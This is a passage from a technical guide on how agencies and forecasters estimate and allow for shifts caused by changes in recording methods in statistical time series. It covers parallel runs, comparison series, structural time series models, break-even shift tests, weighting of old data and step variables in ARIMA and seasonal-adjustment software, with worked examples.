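Britain's border survey, which asks travellers about their trips and spending, moved its interviewers from paper to tablets site by site between September 2017 and April 2018. ONS judged that using both methods at one site would disrupt the fieldwork too much. Smith and colleagues considered modelling each airport separately, but they did not have the separate series, so they used the national totals and a step variable that rose from 0 to 1 with the share of travellers covered by tablets. For visits to the UK by overseas residents, the share was 3 per cent in September, 41 per cent in December and 100 per cent in April. Because Heathrow is so large, the share rose in large jumps, which made the effect of the switch harder to estimate.

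Before the rollout, Smith and colleagues added artificial shifts to old data to see how small a shift they could detect. For overseas visits, the smallest was about 7 per cent at the end of the rollout and 4.5 per cent ten months later. For migrants, few of whom were in the survey, it was still between 19 and 28 per cent after ten months.

Using data to December 2019, Smith and colleagues estimated that tablets had lowered the count of overseas visits by 234,000 a month, with a standard error of 54,000. ONS had already decided not to adjust the series. One reason was that Smith and colleagues had tested ten series, and some would look significant by chance. That argument is weak for overseas visits, because the final estimate is more than four standard errors from zero and would remain significant after a correction for ten tests. The other reason is more convincing. Travellers were changing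 their behaviour as Brexit approached, and the effect of that change could not be separated from the effect of the tablets in the national series.

### Using a related series that did not change

If the agency switched everywhere at once, a similar series recorded with an unchanged method can sometimes serve as a comparison. Suppose a neighbouring region still uses paper, and its average count rose by 5 per cent, from 800 before the switch to 840 after it. If events in the agency's own area also rose by 5 per cent, the average on paper forms would have been 1,050, and the recording effect is again 150.

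The comparison series must respond to the same real changes and must not have a break of its own at the same time. The household survey that DIW Berlin used to check the rise in German sick leave had no such break. Trade data offer another comparison, because one country's exports are another's imports. ONS used EU countries' export figures in its trade adjustments. A partner's figures can be higher or lower than the country's own, as long as the difference stays constant.

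Climate researchers compare a weather station's record with those of nearby stations when the station changes its thermometer, moves or starts taking readings at another time of day. *Multiple Changepoint Detection with Partial Information on Changepoint Times* (2015) subtracts the average of three nearby stations from the record for Tuscaloosa, Alabama. Nearby stations share most of their weather, so the subtraction removes much of the trend and seasonal pattern and makes artificial jumps easier to see.

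A jump in one neighbour's readings can create a false jump in the difference series. If a new thermometer at one of the three stations reads 0.9 degrees higher than the old one, the neighbours' average rises by 0.3 and the difference series falls by 0.3, even though nothing has changed in Tuscaloosa. Averaging more stations shrinks these false jumps but does not eliminate them.

A correction based on a neighbouring station can also be right on average but wrong for particular days. *Bias correction in daily maximum and minimum temperature measurements* (2018) notes that a change in measurement may affect hot and cold days differently. Some methods therefore adjust each reading according to its rank in the station's record, instead of adding the same amount to every reading.

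For official statistics, van den Brakel and colleagues describe models that add a related series to the main one, such as the number of people claiming unemployment benefit alongside a labour force survey. This helps most when the real figures move suddenly, as in the global financial crisis. The usual version assumes that the relationship between the two series stays the same. If they gradually drift apart, perhaps because the rules for claiming benefit change, the estimated recording effect will be wrong. A more cautious version lets the gap between the series vary over time.

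### Projecting the old series forward

Without an overlap or a usable comparison, the remaining option is to infer from the old series what the old method would have shown. Van den Brakel and Roels did this for a Dutch survey of social participation and attitudes to the environment.

Until the end of 2004, interviewers visited people at home throughout the year and asked the questions alongside others about crime and justice. To save money, Statistics Netherlands then moved the questions to a separate telephone survey, conducted only from September to November. It reached only people with a listed number, so the sample included too few young people and ethnic minorities. Because all these changes happened at once, the analysis could at best estimate their combined effect.

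The survey estimate is the true value plus the method's bias, and the old bias disappears into the level, as the first section explained. For each answer category, the model is

$$y_t = L_t + \beta x_t + \varepsilon_t, \qquad L_t = L_{t-1} + R_{t-1}, \qquad R_t = R_{t-1} + \eta_t$$

where $x_t$ is the step variable, 0 until 2004 and 1 from 2005, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the noise. The level $L_t$ moves each year by a slope $R_t$, and the slope itself can change a little through the random term $\eta_t$. A seasonal part is unnecessary because the data are annual. The calculation uses the Kalman filter, a procedure that works through a series one figure at a time and updates its estimates of the level, slope and shift.

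The slope affects the estimated shift. If the paper counts in the running example had been rising by 10 a month and reached 1,000 in the last month, the same trend would have given 1,010, 1,020, 1,030 and 1,040 over the next four months. Their average is 1,025, so the model would estimate a shift of 175 instead of 200.

Van den Brakel and Roels had 11 years of data, eight from the old survey and three from the new. They required the shifts to add up to zero because the shares of people giving each answer must add up to 100 per cent. The table gives their estimates for a question about contact with neighbours, in percentage points with standard errors in brackets.

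| Contact with neighbours | Shift, data to 2006 | Shift, data to 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| At least once a week | +5.02 (0.93) | +4.44 (0.93) |
| Once in two weeks | +0.46 (0.66) | −0.07 (0.56) |
| Less often | −3.92 (0.96) | −3.01 (0.95) |
| Never | −1.56 (0.48) | −1.35 (0.56) |

The redesign made people look more sociable. Another year of data changed the estimates by up to 0.9 points. For people who said they always separated chemical waste, the estimated shift fell from 4.29 to 3.07. Users have to accept such revisions for years after a switch.

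Because the series was short, van den Brakel and Roels tested the approach on artificial series with known shifts, using 10,000 series for each of three lengths. Even with 11 years of data, the estimates were right on average. For the largest shift, set at 0.380 on a logarithmic scale, the standard error was 0.141 with 11 years, 0.124 with 22 and 0.123 with 44. Long histories added little because most of the information comes from the years close to the switch.

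In a further test with survey-like data, the preferred model estimated a true shift of 4.5 points as 4.27 on average. A version that transformed the shares to keep them between 0 and 100 per cent averaged only 3.80. These tests support the method's arithmetic, but none of the artificial series had a sudden real change at the switch. They therefore don't test the method's main weakness, which is that it includes any such change in the estimated shift.

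The estimated recording effect also depends on how the model lets the level move. Smith and colleagues added a shift of 283,000 to past figures for overseas visits, then estimated it with two common models. A model with a smoothly changing slope, like the one above, gave 295,000, with a standard error of 66,000. A model whose level moves at random gave 444,000, with a standard error of 144,000. A standard statistical test had favoured the second model, so an agency that relied on the test alone would have chosen the worse one.

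Statistics Netherlands has often relied on such models without a parallel run, as van den Brakel and colleagues report. When it redesigned its health survey in 2010, for example, it could not afford a large enough overlap. For the labour force survey, it measured the shift in the first interview with a parallel run and estimated the shifts in later interviews with a model. Van den Brakel found the model's estimates unstable just after each switch, although the one for the second interview later settled near 100,000, close to the 108,000 from the parallel run. *Structural Time Series Models for Consumer Confidence indicators* (van den Brakel, Krieg and Smeets, 2024) applies structural models to monthly figures on Dutch consumer confidence and includes a chapter on measuring and correcting discontinuities in them.

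A small parallel run is much more useful when combined with a model. In their Australian simulations, van den Brakel and colleagues started the model from the result of a reduced parallel run and counted the months until the standard error fell to the required 0.9 per cent.

| Parallel run, old survey at full size | Standard error from the run alone | Months after the switch to reach 0.9 per cent |
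|---|---|---|
| None | – | Never; settles near 1.2 per cent |
| 18 months, new survey at 20 per cent | 2.79 per cent | 18 |
| 12 months, new survey at 50 per cent | 1.98 per cent | 12 |
| 18 months, new survey at 50 per cent | 1.38 per cent | 9 |

### Linking the old data to the new

Once an agency has estimated the shift, it can convert the old figures to the new basis, which statisticians call backcasting. In the running example, it could add 200 to every paper month or multiply each one by 1.2 (1,200 ÷ 1,000). A paper month of 1,000 becomes 1,200 either way, but a month of 500 becomes 700 with the constant and 600 with the ratio.

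The choice between a constant and a ratio depends on why the new system records more. If it brought in one large clinic that had never sent in forms and always sees about 200 people a month, the constant is right. If clerks used to lose one form in six, the ratio is right. A constant can also produce impossible percentages. In the Dutch survey, adding the shift of −1.35 points to an old figure of 1 per cent for people who never saw their neighbours would give −0.35 per cent.

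Both methods pass on the error in the estimated shift. The ratio of 1.2 has a standard error of about 0.03, and the same error enters every converted month, so averaging over many years does not reduce it.

A larger danger is that the ratio was different in the past. Suppose that ten years before the switch the clerks lost only one form in 20. A paper count of 950 from that time corresponds to 1,000 on the electronic basis, but multiplying it by 1.2 gives 1,140. The true rise over the ten years, from 1,000 to 1,200, is 20 per cent, but the linked series would show about 5 per cent.

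Van den Brakel and colleagues consider a fixed adjustment often unrealistic over long periods. They give the example of a new industry classification that European statistical offices introduced because the structure of the economy had changed. A conversion measured at the time of the switch therefore could not hold for much earlier years. It is better to reclassify the businesses in some of the old samples, if the agency still has the records.

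Some agencies publish only the size of the shift at the switch. This avoids a doubtful assumption about the distant past, but users then have to join the old and new series themselves, and they know less about the data than the agency does.

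## How large must the shift be before the forecast has to allow for it?

Few forecasters would ignore the running example's jump of 200 when the noise has a standard deviation of 60. A jump of 20 is a harder case, because dropping the paper months would discard 60 figures and leave only four. Keeping the paper months makes the forecast steadier but biased, and which effect matters more depends on the size of the shift.

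### The break-even shift

The series has $n_1$ old-method months and $n_2$ new-method months, $T = n_1 + n_2$ in total, and the true shift is δ. We assume that the forecaster knows the date of the switch, that the level is steady on each side of it, and that the noise is independent from month to month with the same σ throughout.

One possible forecast is the average of all $T$ months. A share $n_1/T$ of those months lies δ away from the new level, so the average misses the new level by $n_1\delta/T$. Its variance is σ²/T. Adding the squared bias, the variance and the noise in the month being forecast gives

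$$\text{MSFE}_{\text{all}} = \sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{T}\right) + \left(\frac{n_1\delta}{T}\right)^2$$

The other forecast is the average of the new months alone, which is also what a model with a step variable gives in this simple case. It has no bias, but its variance is σ²/$n_2$:

$$\text{MSFE}_{\text{new}} = \sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{n_2}\right)$$

The two are equal when the squared bias matches the extra variance, which is σ²(1/$n_2$ − 1/T), or σ²$n_1$/($n_2T$). Multiplying both sides by $T^2/n_1^2$ gives

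$$\delta^2 = \sigma^2\,\frac{T}{n_1 n_2} = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2}\right)$$

The right-hand side is the squared standard error of the estimated shift. The forecaster should therefore leave the old data out of the average when the true shift exceeds one standard error of its estimate.

In the example, allowing for the shift improves the forecast only if the shift is larger than about 31 events a month. If the true shift is 200, the average of all 64 months has a typical error (the square root of the MSFE) of 197, against 67 for the average of the four electronic months. If the true shift is only 20, the typical errors are 63 and 67, so the forecaster does better by ignoring the shift and averaging all 64 months.

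The threshold is roughly σ divided by the square root of $n_2$, so it falls as new months come in. A shift of 25 is worth ignoring after four months of electronic records but not after 12, when the threshold is 19.

The US count of overseas visitors jumped by 5.1 per cent when the method changed. If its noise were 6 per cent of the level, as in the running example, that shift would be just too small to act on after one month but large enough after two.

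The noise may also change with the method. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, show that old data are more useful when the shift is small, when there are few new observations, and when the variance rises at the break. If the electronic system raised σ from 60 to 120, the threshold in the example would rise from 31 to 63. An electronic feed that sometimes fails, as Hawaii's did, could cause such an increase.

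### Testing whether the shift matters for the forecast

The forecaster has only an estimate of the true shift. With four months of electronic records, noise alone would produce an estimated shift of more than 31 in either direction about one time in three.

Boot and Pick designed a test for this situation. The usual test for a structural break starts from the assumption that there was no shift at all. Boot and Pick start from the assumption that the shift is exactly at the break-even size, and reject it only if the estimate is too large to be consistent with that. For a simple average with a known date, the test statistic is

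$$W = \frac{\hat\delta^2}{\sigma^2(1/n_1 + 1/n_2)}$$

where $\hat\delta$ is the estimated shift. In the example it is 200² ÷ 960, or about 42.

Both tests use this statistic. At the 5 per cent level, the usual test rejects when $W$ exceeds 3.84. Boot and Pick's critical value is higher, at 7.00, because a true shift of one standard error produces larger estimates than no shift does. With four electronic months, the usual test rejects when the estimated shift is above 61, and theirs rejects when it is above 82. An estimate of 200 is well above both.

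Their test also concerns the forecast rather than the model's coefficients. A large change in one coefficient may have no effect on next month's figure. For instance, if a new recording system changed only the July seasonal factor, a forecaster could ignore the change when forecasting March.

The stricter critical value would have led to a worse forecast in the first month of the switch. The first electronic figure was 1,150, so $W$ was 150² ÷ 3,660, or 6.1. That was above the usual critical value but below Boot and Pick's. A forecaster who therefore averaged all 61 months would have predicted 1,002 for the next month, and the count was 1,260. That forecast would have been 258 too low, while repeating the single electronic figure would have been 110 too low.

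A 5 per cent test guards mainly against allowing for a shift that is too small to matter. With four new months, that mistake raises the typical error from 60.5 to 67.1 at most. Ignoring a real shift can produce an error with no upper limit, and the typical error is 98 if the true shift is 82. Boot and Pick developed their test for economic series, in which many statistically significant breaks turn out not to matter for forecasting (discussed in a later section). Someone who knows that the agency has changed its method has good reason to expect a shift, and should require less evidence before allowing for one.

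### Why an unknown date raises the threshold

If nobody has announced the date of the switch, the forecaster must estimate it, and the estimate may be too early or too late. In the example, dating the switch a month late leaves only three electronic months to average and raises the typical error from 67 to 69. Dating it a month early includes one paper month in the five-month average, which lowers the forecast by 40 and raises the typical error to 77. Dating it two months early raises the typical error to 93.

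These mistakes make the new-data forecast less accurate, so the shift must be larger before that forecast is better than the average of the whole series. Boot and Pick used simulations of a long series to find the break-even size. It was about 3 standard errors for a break 15 per cent of the way through, and about 1.2 for one 85 per cent of the way through. They explain the difference partly by the search, which cannot place a break too close to either end of the series. A break near the end therefore tends to be dated too early. The new-data average then includes a few old months, which lowers its variance, and when the shift is small this can outweigh the bias they add.

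The switch in the example comes 94 per cent of the way through the series. Boot and Pick's results for breaks at 90 and 95 per cent put the break-even size between 1.2 and 1.5 standard errors, or 37 to 46 events a month, instead of 31. The 5 per cent critical value rises from 7.00 to between 11.8 and 13.7, so the estimated shift would have to be more than about 110 events a month to be significant. These figures are approximations for long series, and even the shortest series in their simulations had 18 observations after the break, whereas the example has four.

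Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich (2011), in *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks*, illustrate how much it helps to know the date. They simulated series of 100 observations with a shift of half of σ before the last five. Compared with the plain average of all 100, a forecast that used the true date and size had an MSFE 11 per cent lower, and one that used estimates of both from the data had an MSFE 2 per cent higher. For a third forecast, they assumed only that the break was somewhere in the last quarter of the series, excluding the final 2 per cent, and averaged the best weights over all the dates in that range. Its MSFE was 7 per cent lower than the plain average's.

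Other methods avoid estimating a date. Li, Lyu and Wang (2026), in *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting*, compare each long stretch of recent data with all the shorter ones and keep the longest whose estimate fits the recent figures almost as well as the shorter stretches' own estimates do. They decide how much worse a fit to allow by resampling the recent figures many times to see how far the estimate moves by chance. In the example, averages resampled from the four electronic months would typically fall about 22 away from 1,200. The average of all 64 months is nearly 190 away, so the method would reject it.

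When a recording change has been announced, a forecaster can usually use the known-date threshold. The main risk is taking the date from the wrong announcement, such as the news about the I-94 form, instead of from the later change in the US visitor count.

### Mixing old and new months

So far the choice has been between using the old months in full and dropping them. A forecaster can also give them a reduced weight. Let $w$ be the weight on the average of the old months and $1 - w$ the weight on the average of the new ones. The forecast then has a bias of $w\delta$ in size, and its MSFE is

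$$\sigma^2 + w^2\delta^2 + w^2\frac{\sigma^2}{n_1} + (1-w)^2\frac{\sigma^2}{n_2}$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives the best weight:

$$w = \frac{\sigma^2/n_2}{\delta^2 + \sigma^2/n_1 + \sigma^2/n_2}$$

In the example, σ²/$n_2$ is 900 and σ²/$n_1$ is 60. With no shift, the weight on the paper months is 94 per cent, which is their share of the 64 months. The weight falls to 26 per cent with a shift of 50 and to about 2 per cent with a shift of 200. That 2 per cent weight moves the forecast from 1,200 to 1,196.

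Pesaran and colleagues derived this result by allowing each month its own weight. They found that all months on the same side of a single break should get the same weight, however old they are. With a shift of 50, each electronic month gets 18.5 per cent of the weight and each paper month gets 0.43 per cent. The MSFE is then σ² × (1 + the weight on one electronic month), or 3,600 × 1.185, which gives a typical error of 65.

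Boot and Pick write the same mixture as a weighted average of the two forecasts they compare. The weight on the all-months average is 1/(1 + ζ), where ζ is the squared ratio of the true shift to its standard error. At the break-even shift, ζ is 1, so the best forecast is halfway between the two.

An older approach, from Pesaran and Timmermann, is to choose an estimation window, which is the number of recent months to average with equal weight. A window that reaches slightly past the break can be better than one that stops at it. For a simple average, the best length is

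$$n^* = \frac{n_2}{1 - \sigma^2/(2\delta^2 n_2)}$$

unless the shift is so small that the whole series is best. In the example that happens below a shift of about 22. With a shift of 50 the formula gives 4.9 months, so the forecaster should include one paper month. With a shift of 200 it gives 4.05, so the forecaster should include none.

The mixture is slightly more accurate than the best window. With a shift of 50, the typical error is 65.3 for the mixture and 66.5 for the window. The window takes its old data from the last paper month alone, so that month's noise goes straight into the forecast. The mixture spreads the weight over all 60 paper months, so their noise largely cancels. This adds no bias, because the bias depends only on the total weight. Anatolyev and Kitov (2007), in *Using all observations when forecasting under structural breaks*, had already extended the window approach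 similarly, with a different weight for each interval between breaks.

The same tradeoff applies to more complicated models. Brock and Nagler (2026), in *Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization*, derive upper limits on forecast error for linear models and neural networks after a break. In these limits, the error from old data grows with the square of its share of the window, as the squared bias does here. A small share of old data therefore adds little error, and including some can help when the break is small.

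### The shift has to be estimated too

The best weight depends on δ, which the forecaster does not know. The forecaster can use the estimated shift instead, but the estimate has a standard error of 31, and its error affects the weight. The table shows how this affects the typical error in the example, assuming normally distributed noise and a known σ. The last column replaces ζ with the test statistic $W$, as Boot and Pick do.

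| True shift | Average of all 64 months | Average of the four new months | Best mixture, true shift known | Mixture, shift estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.5 | 67.1 | 60.5 | 63.6 |
| 31 | 67.1 | 67.1 | 63.9 | 65.7 |
| 50 | 76.5 | 67.1 | 65.3 | 67.5 |
| 100 | 111.6 | 67.1 | 66.5 | 68.5 |
| 200 | 197.0 | 67.1 | 66.9 | 67.5 |

The estimated mixture forecasts better than the four new months alone when the shift is near zero or near the threshold, and slightly worse when the shift is larger. Its error never becomes large, unlike that of the average of all 64 months. But a forecaster who is confident that the shift is larger than about 50 can use the new months alone.

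Pesaran and Timmermann found much the same for windows. In their simulations, choosing the window by the estimated tradeoff generally gave a slightly higher MSFE than using only the data after the estimated break. They attribute this to errors in the estimated date and size of the break.

The column for a known shift is also of limited use. Anyone who knew the shift was exactly 50 would add 50 to every paper month and average all 64 months, with a typical error of 60.5, instead of mixing the two averages.

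The weight formula is more useful when the forecaster knows roughly how large such shifts tend to be, but not their direction. The MSFE averaged over many switches depends on δ only through the average of δ². If similar switches have moved counts by about 50 in either direction, the forecaster can put 50 into the formula and give the old months 26 per cent, without estimating anything from the four new figures. If such switches usually raise the count by about 150, give or take 50, the forecaster can add 150 to the paper months and then use the same weight. In the example, the forecast is then 0.26 × 1,150 + 0.74 × 1,200, or 1,187.

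This works only if the earlier switches were similar, and the laboratory reports in Indianapolis show that even a single switch can affect one disease far more than another.

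## Should the forecaster model the break or start afresh from the new level?

The jump of 200 in the running example is easily large enough that a forecaster has to allow for it. Adding a step variable gave the same forecast, 1,200, as averaging only the four electronic months, and a little algebra shows why.

### When the two methods agree

Fitting the step model by least squares means choosing the old level $L$ and the shift β that minimise

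$$\sum_{\text{paper}} (y_t - L)^2 + \sum_{\text{electronic}} (y_t - L - \beta)^2$$

Because β can take any value, $L + \beta$ can fit the electronic months equally well whatever $L$ is. The best fit sets $L + \beta$ to the electronic average, 1,200, and $L$ to the paper average, 1,000. If every paper figure had been 500 higher, $L$ would be 1,500, β would be −300 and the forecast would still be 1,200.

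This result holds only if the noise is independent and the series has no trend or seasonal pattern. SAS advises forecasters who care only about the latest level or trend to fit the model to just the data after the jump, because that is simpler. It recommends step variables when something else stays the same across the jump, such as the seasonal pattern, the size of the noise or the way one month's noise carries over into the next.

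Four months is very little data for estimating any of these. A straight line through the four electronic figures rises by 12 a month and gives a forecast of 1,230, although the series has no trend. Because of noise, that slope has a standard error of 27 a month. In a model with a step variable and one slope for all 64 months, the slope's standard error is less than half an event a month. If the forecaster allows for a trend, the typical error for month 65 is 95 using only the electronic months and 67 using all 64 months.

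The carry-over of noise from one month to the next is just as hard to estimate from the four figures. They fall below, above, below and above their average, so the estimate is about −0.8, as if a high month usually led to a low one. Using it would lower the forecast to 1,185. With sixty months of paper records, the forecaster would see that the carry-over is close to zero.

### Forecasting the first December on the new system

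The months recorded on paper matter most when the series is seasonal. Suppose the agency switched in August, so that month 65 is December. On paper, December averaged 1,150, a seasonal factor of 1.15, while August to November were at the usual level of 1,000. The four electronic months don't include a December, so their average of 1,200 would be far too low as a forecast for month 65 if the December peak is still there.

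The forecaster has to combine the old seasonal factor $s$ with the shift β, and can do so in two ways:

$$F_{\text{additive}} = Ls + \beta \qquad\qquad F_{\text{proportional}} = Ls\left(1 + \frac{\beta}{L}\right) = Ls + \beta s$$

An additive shift changes the count by the same number of events every month, so the December forecast is 1,150 + 200 = 1,350. A proportional shift changes it by the same percentage every month, so the forecast is 1,150 × 1.2 = 1,380. The forecasts differ by β(s − 1), where β is the 200-event shift and s is the month's seasonal factor. The difference is 30 in December and zero in a month with a factor of 1. In a quiet month with a factor of 0.70, the additive forecast is 900 and the proportional forecast is 840.

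Either forecast is much better than ignoring the season. Suppose the shift is additive and the forecaster fits a model with a step variable and a separate effect for each calendar month. The squared error averages 5,400, of which 3,600 comes from December's own noise, 900 from estimating the new level and 900 from estimating the December effect from five paper years. The typical error is the square root of 5,400, or 73. Averaging the four electronic months avoids the error from estimating a December effect, but the forecast is 150 too low, which raises its typical error to 164.

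The table continues this calculation as electronic months accumulate, always forecasting the following December and assuming that the seasonal pattern has not changed. Once there are at least 12 electronic months, the forecaster who starts afresh averages the electronic Decembers.

| Electronic months | Typical error, electronic months only | Typical error, all months with a step variable |
|---|---|---|
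| 4 | 164 | 73 |
| 12 | 85 | 67 |
| 36 | 69 | 64 |
| 60 | 66 | 63 |

The paper months are a great help in the first year and make little difference after the third.

The data from before the switch help only if at least part of the December peak survives. With four electronic months, the model with the old December effect is better than the average of the new months if the true peak has shrunk from 150 events to no less than about 78. The first electronic December will not settle whether the peak has survived. The typical error is 73, so any figure between about 1,200 and 1,500 would be consistent with the old pattern, and 1,200 is also what the agency would record if the peak had vanished.

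A short new record can also distort the estimated shift. If August to November usually ran 5 per cent above the level, the electronic average of 1,200 would be 1,143 after seasonal adjustment, and the shift would be 143 instead of 200. The Dutch survey of social participation had this problem when it moved to autumn-only interviews. Van den Brakel and Roels found seasonal effects in several of the old quarterly series, which account for part of the jumps, but the samples were too small and the series too short to establish the effects firmly.

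### Choosing between an additive and a proportional shift

Whether to model the shift as proportional or additive depends on why the new system records more, as it does when an agency converts old figures, and especially on whether the extra events also rise in December. If the new system captures forms that clerks used to lose, the shift is proportional only if clerks lost the same share all year. If it adds a clinic, the shift is additive only if that clinic has no December rush.

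A forecaster can seldom choose between the two versions from the figures alone. In the example, August to November all have a factor of 1, so both versions fit the four electronic months equally well. Their December forecasts differ by 30 events, half of σ. An agency would need more than 30 Decembers to detect a gap of that size reliably from Decembers alone. A forecaster with no information about the cause can use the midpoint of the two December forecasts, 1,365, which is at most 15 from either version. That raises the typical error from 73 to 75, while choosing the wrong version raises it to 79.

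A forecaster who expects a proportional shift can work in logarithms, where the effects add. The logs of the old level (6.908), the December factor (0.140) and the ratio 1.2 (0.182) sum to 7.230, the log of 1,380. The forecaster can therefore fit an ordinary step variable and monthly effects to the logged series and convert the forecast back. The converted forecast is a median, and the mean is two or three events higher here. Zero has no logarithm, so the method doesn't work for rare diseases in small districts, where some months have no events.

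Seasonal-adjustment software can choose between logs and raw figures automatically. *Linearisation with the TRAMO and RegARIMA models*, part of the documentation for the program JDemetra+, describes a test that fits the same standard seasonal model to the series and to its logs, puts the errors on the same scale, and keeps the version with the smaller errors. By default it slightly favours logs. With 60 paper months and four electronic ones, this test mostly shows whether the old seasonal swings grew with the level. It can't show whether electronic reporting added a fixed number of events or a fixed share. If the swings are proportional but the shift is additive, the forecaster can subtract 200 from the electronic months before taking logs and add it back to the forecast.

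### Where the step variable belongs

When noise carries over from month to month, the position of the step variable in the model affects the forecast. An autoregression is a model that predicts each figure from earlier figures in the same series. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024), in *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*, use the simplest version:

$$y_t = \gamma + \rho\, y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

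Here γ is the intercept, ρ is the persistence, and $\varepsilon_t$ is new noise. The persistence is the share of last month's departure from the level that remains this month. The series settles at a level of γ/(1 − ρ), so with a persistence of 0.6 and a level of 1,000, the intercept is 400.

If the step variable is added to the intercept, it needs a coefficient of 80, which raises the intercept to 480 and the long-run level to 1,200. The model then gives 480 + 0.6 × 1,000 = 1,080 for the month of the switch, because it carries over 60 per cent of the last paper month's figure. The electronic system records about 1,200 straight away, so the model is about 120 too low, which is the persistence times the shift. Without noise, the model's path over the four months is 1,080, 1,128, 1,157 and 1,174.

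A recording change normally moves the published figure at once, so the step variable should go in a regression whose errors follow the autoregression:

$$y_t = L + \beta x_t + n_t, \qquad n_t = \rho\, n_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

The shift now moves the level by the full 200 in the first month, and only the noise $n_t$ carries over. *SARIMAX and ARIMA*, a help page for the Python library statsmodels, gives the same form for one of the library's main models. That model subtracts the regression effect from both this month's figure and last month's before applying the persistence.

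Putting the step in the wrong place would have a large effect in the example. Suppose the paper months had shown a persistence of 0.6 and the last of them was exactly 1,000. With the step in the intercept, the four electronic months give a new intercept of 513, which implies a long-run level of 1,283, higher than any figure the electronic system has produced. The forecast for month 65 is 513 + 0.6 × 1,220 = 1,245. With the step in the regression, the estimated level is 1,183 and the forecast is 1,205.

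The choice between the two forms can matter for forecasting just after a switch, because the month that the intercept form misses is then a large part of the new data. The miss of 120 raises the implied level by 300 divided by the number of new months, which is 75 after four months and about 12 after two years. MathWorks' *Alternative ARIMA Model Representations* says that the two forms differ very little for forecasting and that the choice matters mainly for interpreting the coefficient, which is reasonable for a long series with an ordinary predictor.

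The change belongs in the intercept when its effect builds up over time. Suppose a clinic publishes the number of open cases at the end of each month, and 60 per cent of cases stay open from one month to the next. With 400 new cases a month, the count settles at 1,000. If electronic reporting then captures 80 more new cases a month, the count rises to 1,080, then 1,128, and slowly approaches 1,200. MATILDA's *Autoregressive moving-average model with exogenous inputs*, a teaching page on models for diary data, gives a similar example in which a person takes time at the weekend to wind down from Friday's stress.

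Forecasters often confuse the two forms, and R-bloggers' *The ARIMAX model muddle* (2010) attributes part of the confusion to textbooks and the help files of the statistical language R. A forecaster can find out which form a program uses by giving it an artificial series that jumps from 1,000 to 1,200 and checking whether the fitted values jump at once.

### Intervention analysis and seasonal-adjustment software

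Statisticians call this modelling intervention analysis. Box and Tiao (1975) developed it to estimate how a known event affects a series whose noise depends on its own past, and applied it to smog in Los Angeles and to the consumer price index. They used difference equations, which relate each value to earlier ones, so that the effect could build up or fade over time. A recording change that raises the count at once needs only the simplest case. Florida State University's *Intervention Analysis* writes this case as a step variable plus noise that follows an ARIMA model, which extends the autoregression.

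Many ARIMA models use differencing, which means they model the change from month to month instead of the figure itself. The step variable then has to be differenced too, as *The ARIMA Procedure*, a chapter of a software manual, points out using Box and Tiao's ozone data. A differenced step variable is 1 in the month of the switch and 0 in every other month. If the forecaster leaves it as a run of ones, the model includes a rise every month. In the example, the figures for the electronic months changed by 150, 110, −90 and 50 from the month before, an average of 55. A model with the undifferenced step would add 55 to the last figure and forecast 1,275, while the correct version would forecast 1,220.

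The U.S. Census Bureau builds such variables into X-13ARIMA-SEATS, a seasonal-adjustment program that official agencies use. Its manual describes them as simple forms of Box and Tiao's interventions, and the program differences them automatically. The table matches some of them to recording changes.

| Variable | Its values | Recording change it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Level shift | −1 before the switch, 0 from then on | A clean step, as in the US visitor count |
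| Ramp | A fixed negative number, then a straight climb to 0 | A rollout that reaches offices at a steady pace |
| Additive outlier | 1 in a single month, 0 in all others | A one-month surge when reports start to arrive sooner |
| Temporary level shift | 1 between two dates, 0 outside them | The double counting of UK imports in early 2022 |
| Seasonal outlier | Before the switch, 1 in one calendar month and −1/11 in the others; 0 afterwards | A change in one month's seasonal effect |

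The Census Bureau codes a level shift as −1 before the break and 0 from then on, instead of 0 and then 1, so that the rest of the model describes the latest level. Both codings give the same forecast if the forecaster extends them correctly. The variable that goes from 0 to 1 has to stay at 1 in the months being forecast. If the forecaster leaves those cells at 0, the forecast will be 1,000, the old level.

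The program can also search every month for unexplained shifts. A forecaster who knows the date of the switch can enter the variable directly. If the agency changes its method again, van den Brakel and Roels recommend a separate variable for each change.

The Census Bureau warns against ordinary regression, which treats the errors as independent, because errors in monthly series usually are not. In the example, a persistence of 0.6 in the errors would raise the standard error of the four-month average from 30 to 46, so an ordinary regression would considerably understate the uncertainty of the estimated shift.

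### Reasons to start afresh

Dropping the old months is simple and avoids the risk of carrying over patterns that no longer apply. A forecaster who fits a step variable assumes that only the level changed, and the forecasts can be bad if that is wrong. For example, Castle and colleagues fitted an autoregression to monthly UK output for 2019 and 2020, which included the Covid lockdowns, and forecast the following 18 months. The plain model forecast well despite fitting the past very poorly. Adding four step variables and three variables for single months made the model fit the past closely but forecast badly.

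Part of their explanation is that leaving a jump out of the model pushes the estimated persistence towards 1, which keeps the forecast close to the latest figure. The step variables removed that protection. They also treated the lockdowns as changes in level alone, although the persistence may have changed too. Castle and colleagues propose adding the product of each step variable and the previous month's figure, so that the persistence can differ before and after the break. Four months of electronic records are too few to estimate this term.

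This is weaker evidence against modelling a recording change, because the forecaster knows its date and a new way of counting seldom changes the persistence of the series. Castle and colleagues find that forecasts with a step variable are nearly unbiased when persistence stays the same. Modelling the change is riskier when the new system counts something different. Canada's "immigrant" category came to include travellers who pressed the wrong button at a kiosk, and their number probably follows total traffic more closely than immigration. The old seasonal pattern of immigration would then be a poor guide to the new figures.

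The old data can still help forecast the total. If electronic reporting changes a split of 600 and 400 to 700 and 300, the forecaster can predict a December total of 1,150 from the whole series and give the first category 70 per cent of it, or 805. This assumes that the shares are the same in December as in the four months observed.

Starting afresh becomes more attractive as the new record grows, but it is not always the better choice. Foley tried it for Irish retail sales by fitting separate models to the years before and after the July peak changed. Even with 68 months of new data, the seasonally adjusted series was more volatile than with a single model covering the break, so the office kept the single model.

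### Adjusting the old data and then forecasting normally

A forecaster can also convert the old months to the new basis, by adding 200 or multiplying by 1.2, and treat the whole series as if the electronic system had always produced it. If the shift is estimated from the same series with the same model, this gives the same forecast as a step variable. Converting is convenient because many forecasting programs don't accept step variables. Multiplying by 1.2 raises the noise in the paper months from 60 to 72, whereas adding 200 leaves it unchanged.

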